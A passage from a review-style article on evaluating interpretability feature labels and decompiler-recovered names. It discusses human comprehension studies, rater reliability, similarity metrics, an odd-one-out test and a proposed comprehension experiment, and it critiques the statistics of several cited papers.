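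Choosing the best of several labels for a feature also needs a baseline. In function naming, Koller and Schmidt found that picking one of a model's three proposed names at random, instead of its first choice, lowered token F1 by 0.073, so the model's ranking was informative. Chen had Jev choose between the existing Neuronpedia labels for each of 49 features. Jev chose the same label on the stored and new excerpts for 36 features, compared with about 23 expected by chance. But its choices differed between two halves of the same set of excerpts roughly as often as between the two sets, so the sample was too small to tell whether the way the excerpts were cut had changed the choice.

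## Human ratings and tests of understanding

Human judgment is an alternative to automatic scores, which often disagree with each other and can change for the same label when the sample of excerpts changes. Studies with people measure different things. Some measure whether people agree with each other, some whether an automatic score agrees with people's ratings, and a few whether a name helps anyone understand the thing it describes. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, because people can agree closely about a name that doesn't help them understand what it describes.

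### Recovered names and correct answers

Yang, Grandel and colleagues, in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), tested whether recovered names help people understand code. They gave four decompiled functions to 40 people with reverse-engineering experience: 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person. For each function, each participant received, at random, either the plain output of the Hex-Rays decompiler or the same output with variable names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool. Participants then answered two questions, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line.

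People given the added names were slightly less likely to answer correctly and took about 26 seconds longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. For someone who would answer a question correctly 65% of the time without the names, the 95% confidence interval with them runs from about 52% to 73%.

DIRTY's names improved answers about a function that joins two file paths but misled many people about `postorder`, which visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each one. DIRTY gave the arguments of `postorder` reasonable names but swapped two of them. Almost everyone with the plain output matched the arguments to their purposes, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's names got this wrong. The people who got it right said they had checked how the code used each argument, while the others had trusted the names.

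Participants still rated DIRTY's variable names about one point higher on a five-point scale than the decompiler's placeholders. Ratings of DIRTY's types and the decompiler's did not differ significantly, and people did slightly better with types they had rated as less helpful (a correlation of 0.10). So people's preferences are a poor guide to whether names help them.

The study didn't test function names. Both versions of the code kept the developer's function names, such as `buffer_append_path_len`, which describes most of what that function does. An analyst with a stripped binary wouldn't have this clue and might benefit more from recovered variable names.

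### Do the similarity scores predict understanding?

Yang and colleagues also measured how similar DIRTY's names and types were to the originals, using automatic measures and ratings from 12 experienced programmers. The programmers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the experts who graded function names for BinJudgeBench. The table gives the rank correlations between similarity and participants' time and correctness.

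| Measure of similarity to the original | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard (share of overlapping text fragments) | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| CodeBLEU (BLEU adapted to code) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| VarCLR | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Programmers' ratings, variable names | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Programmers' ratings, types | 0.11 | 0.05 |

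If names with higher similarity scores were more helpful, the scores would correlate negatively with answer time and positively with correctness. Only BERTScore has a clearly positive correlation with correctness, and none of the measures correlates with faster answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that these measures don't predict gains in comprehension, and suggest that people may rely too much on names that look good.

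These correlations don't show that more accurate names do harm. Each function had only one set of DIRTY names, so each measure has at most four values, and the correlations compare just four functions. The functions also differed in how hard their questions were. If DIRTY happened to do best on the function with the hardest questions, more similar names would go with slower and worse answers even if they helped everyone who saw them.

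One sign of this problem in the table is that BLEU, CodeBLEU and VarCLR have identical correlations, though they work quite differently. Rank correlation depends only on order, so this would happen if all three ranked the four functions in the same order. The paper's small p-values, some below 0.001, are also misleading because the calculation counts every participant's answer as new evidence about the measure.

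A better test would use dozens of functions, measure how much the added names improve the answers for each function, and check whether the improvement is larger where the names score higher. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the similarity measures predict usefulness.

### Analysts with a language model

Basque and colleagues studied longer and more realistic work, recording 24 novices and 24 experts for a total of 109 hours. Each person analysed two small programs, one with a language model built into the decompiler and one without, and then explained in writing how to get a secret out of the program. Two researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8, mostly by checking for specific facts, such as the name of an encryption algorithm. They agreed on 98% of the individual points.

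With the model, the average number of recovered names, types and comments rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. (The paper puts the increase at "at least 66%", but these averages give 56% and 63%.)

People who recovered more items by hand tended to get higher grades, but the number of items the model created did not correlate significantly with grades. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is part of understanding a function, because the analyst has to commit to an idea of what it does. The reverse is also possible, since people who understand a program find it easier to name its parts. People who read the model's summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves tended to understand the program faster, which fits both explanations.

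The model's names were about as accurate overall as people's. On 13 functions that implement well-known algorithms, 85% of the model's names matched the original in meaning, compared with 66% of people's. The paper calls this difference significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, possibly a misprint for 0.04. On 37 other functions, the figures were 57% and 65%, which is not a significant difference. So a name can be correct and still add little, perhaps because the function doesn't matter for the task.

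The model's benefit depended on experience. Basque and colleagues divided each person's grade by the time taken. With the model, this rate rose by about 98% for novices, who then no longer differed significantly from experts. The experts' rate didn't change significantly.

The novices' gain may be much smaller than 98%. The paper reports that novices without the model averaged 0.04 points per minute in the main result but 0.06 in an earlier check. With the model they averaged 0.07, which is only about 17% more than 0.06. The rate can also rise just because people stop sooner, even if they understand no more.

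As in the DIRTY study, people's opinions didn't always match their results. Experts rated several of the model's functions as useful, although the experts' measured performance hardly changed. Three participants also reported a security flaw that didn't exist after the model suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved.

### Ratings of feature labels

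Feature labels have had less testing with people. For its 2023 neuron project, OpenAI hired contractors to evaluate labels and to write their own, which beat GPT-4's. People also judged the simulated activations. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, larger models did this task better but had not reached human performance. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are more than three years old.

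Paulo and colleagues compared people's ratings with their five activity-prediction scores. Raters saw a label and an excerpt and chose one of four grades. The lowest was "not related to the text", and the highest meant that the label described the activation of the tokens. The comparison covered 81 labels and 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per label. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Surprisal and embedding had much lower correlations, at 0.34 and 0.32.

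With only 81 labels, the gap between fuzzing and detection could be chance. Fuzzing may also have an advantage because the top grade concerns the active tokens, which are what fuzzing tests. More importantly, none of the four grades penalises a label for covering text on which the feature is inactive, so a score can agree well with these ratings and still fail to detect labels that are too broad.

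Studies of image models often have the same weakness. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters judged each neuron's label against the ten images that activated the neuron most. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) also showed raters the top ten images and asked whether the description fitted most of them.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* showed that when raters see only inputs that activate a feature, their ratings measure only recall, however well the raters agree. A hundred careful raters could all agree that "legal text" fits ten legal citations, but they couldn't tell that the label is too broad without also seeing legal text that doesn't activate the feature.

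### A better question for raters

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025; a later version is called *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues show each rater a label and 15 images, and the rater selects the images that contain the concept. They then calculate the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations, which the rater never sees. A broad label scores lower because raters select images on which the neuron is inactive.

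At $0.004 per answer, having three raters check all 50,000 images would cost $600 per label. To reduce this cost, Oikarinen and colleagues used a cheap image model, SigLIP, to estimate which images contain the concept, then sampled more of the images likely to affect the correlation. After using weights to correct for this oversampling, they needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

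Raters also make mistakes, giving wrong answers 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. In the running example, raters would accept 87 of the 100 legal citations but also about 1,287 of the 9,900 other excerpts, so even the right label would appear to have a precision of only 6%.

Having several raters per image helps, as long as the researchers take the concept's rarity into account. If $k$ out of $m$ raters say that the concept is present, the probability that they are right is

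$$P = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the probability before anyone has looked. With an error rate of 13% and a concept that appears in 1% of images, a single "yes" gives a probability of only 6%. Two out of two give 31%, and three out of three give 75%. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it is overconfident about images that mislead everyone.

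The main study cost $720 and tested 1,000 labels from five methods, with two raters for each of 90 images per label. A one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations ranked first for both image models. The raters' ranking of the five methods was close to the ranking from automatic scoring with SigLIP, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as evidence that the automatic scoring is reliable.

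However, SigLIP helped choose the images for this comparison, supplied $\beta$ for each image, and helped write the winning method's labels. When the team used a fixed $\beta$ of 1% instead, the same method won. The full ranking still matched SigLIP's for one image model, but for the other, the method SigLIP ranked fourth came second. These results are fairly good evidence for the winning method, but weaker evidence that SigLIP can replace people.

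Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that crowd workers aren't experts and may favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge. A worker who doesn't know what a legal citation looks like can't apply the label "legal citations" correctly, even if the label is accurate.

### Finding the odd one out

A label can get a low rating because the feature itself is hard to interpret. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests for this by leaving out the label. The reader sees five 32-token excerpts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The active tokens are marked in the other four, and random tokens are marked in the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

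The researchers took the test themselves on 105 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall, and 78% when the four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Strong language models did well and badly on the same features as people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 8B was a poor substitute for people, with an accuracy of 27% and a correlation of 0.52.

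Two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 features correlated at 0.87, but the scores were based on only three to five questions per feature. With so few questions, chance should usually make the correlation lower, unless both people answered the same questions. In that case, the 0.87 would partly reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than of the features.

The human scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and at 0.48 with detection scores. Since the odd-one-out test uses no labels, this suggests a fuzzing score depends heavily on how clear the feature's pattern is and not just on the label. Fuzzing and the odd-one-out test also both show marked tokens. A reader might notice that the marks in one excerpt fall on random words without working out what the other four have in common.

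In a variation, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different range of activation strengths. When four excerpts were among the strongest and one was very weak, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. It did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, at finding a strong excerpt among weak ones. The strongest excerpts seem to share something that the weak ones lack, so a label that describes only the strongest may not fit the rest.

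The odd-one-out test can't show whether "legal citations" or "legal text" is the better label for a feature, or whether a reader knows exactly where the feature's concept ends. Paulo and Belrose draw the odd excerpt from text that activates other features. This text is seldom similar to the other excerpts, so a reader can usually spot it by noticing a broad theme such as law. The test is most useful when a feature's label scores badly. If people easily find the odd excerpt, the other excerpts share a visible pattern, and a better label may exist.

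### Why experts rejected 19 of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that Delphi wrote for the first 50 features of one Gemma SAE. They required a label to cover most of the feature's activations, run to at most two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels did not meet these requirements.

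| Main reason for failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". One of the long labels had 89 words for a pattern that Parkhamchuk and Payne described in 14.

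These criteria cover edge cases and weak activations, so they can catch broad labels that a rating of the top ten excerpts can't. But the same team chose and applied the criteria, so another group might reject different labels. The 38% failure rate also comes from only one layer of one model.

The labels that interpretability researchers wrote to meet these criteria averaged 58% on detection over 27 features, compared with 85% for Delphi's. But in Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels written by people scored about as well as a model's.

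Either the scorer undervalued better labels, or the experts were wrong about which labels were better. Testing whether people can do more with one label than with the other would settle this, but collecting more ratings from the same experts wouldn't.

### What a comprehension test for labels could look like

No published study seems to have tested whether feature labels help people understand a language model, the way Yang and colleagues tested variable names. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a large study in which people predicted whether an image would strongly activate a neuron, but the participants saw example images, not text labels. The following design is therefore only a proposal.

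Suppose a language model sometimes invents court cases. Participants see six features that are active when this happens and choose which one to weaken to make the model stop. The researchers then weaken each feature and measure the effect, so the right answer comes from the model's behaviour rather than anyone's opinion of the labels.

Two groups would see labels, each from a different explainer. A third group would see only example excerpts, to test whether labels add anything to the evidence behind them. A fourth would see shuffled labels, to measure how much wrong labels mislead people, as the swapped names in `postorder` did.

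Such a test would measure how useful a label is for a particular task. As in a choice test, the result for a label like "legal text" would depend on the other features. A label that accurately describes a feature's input could also fail, because this task depends on the feature's effect on the output.

The test would need about 330 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 75% correct. Yang and colleagues analysed 273 in total. But a question about a feature should take less time than one about a page of decompiled code, so each participant could answer many more. Researchers could then include hundreds of features and check whether labels with higher automatic scores lead to better answers, which isn't possible with only four functions.
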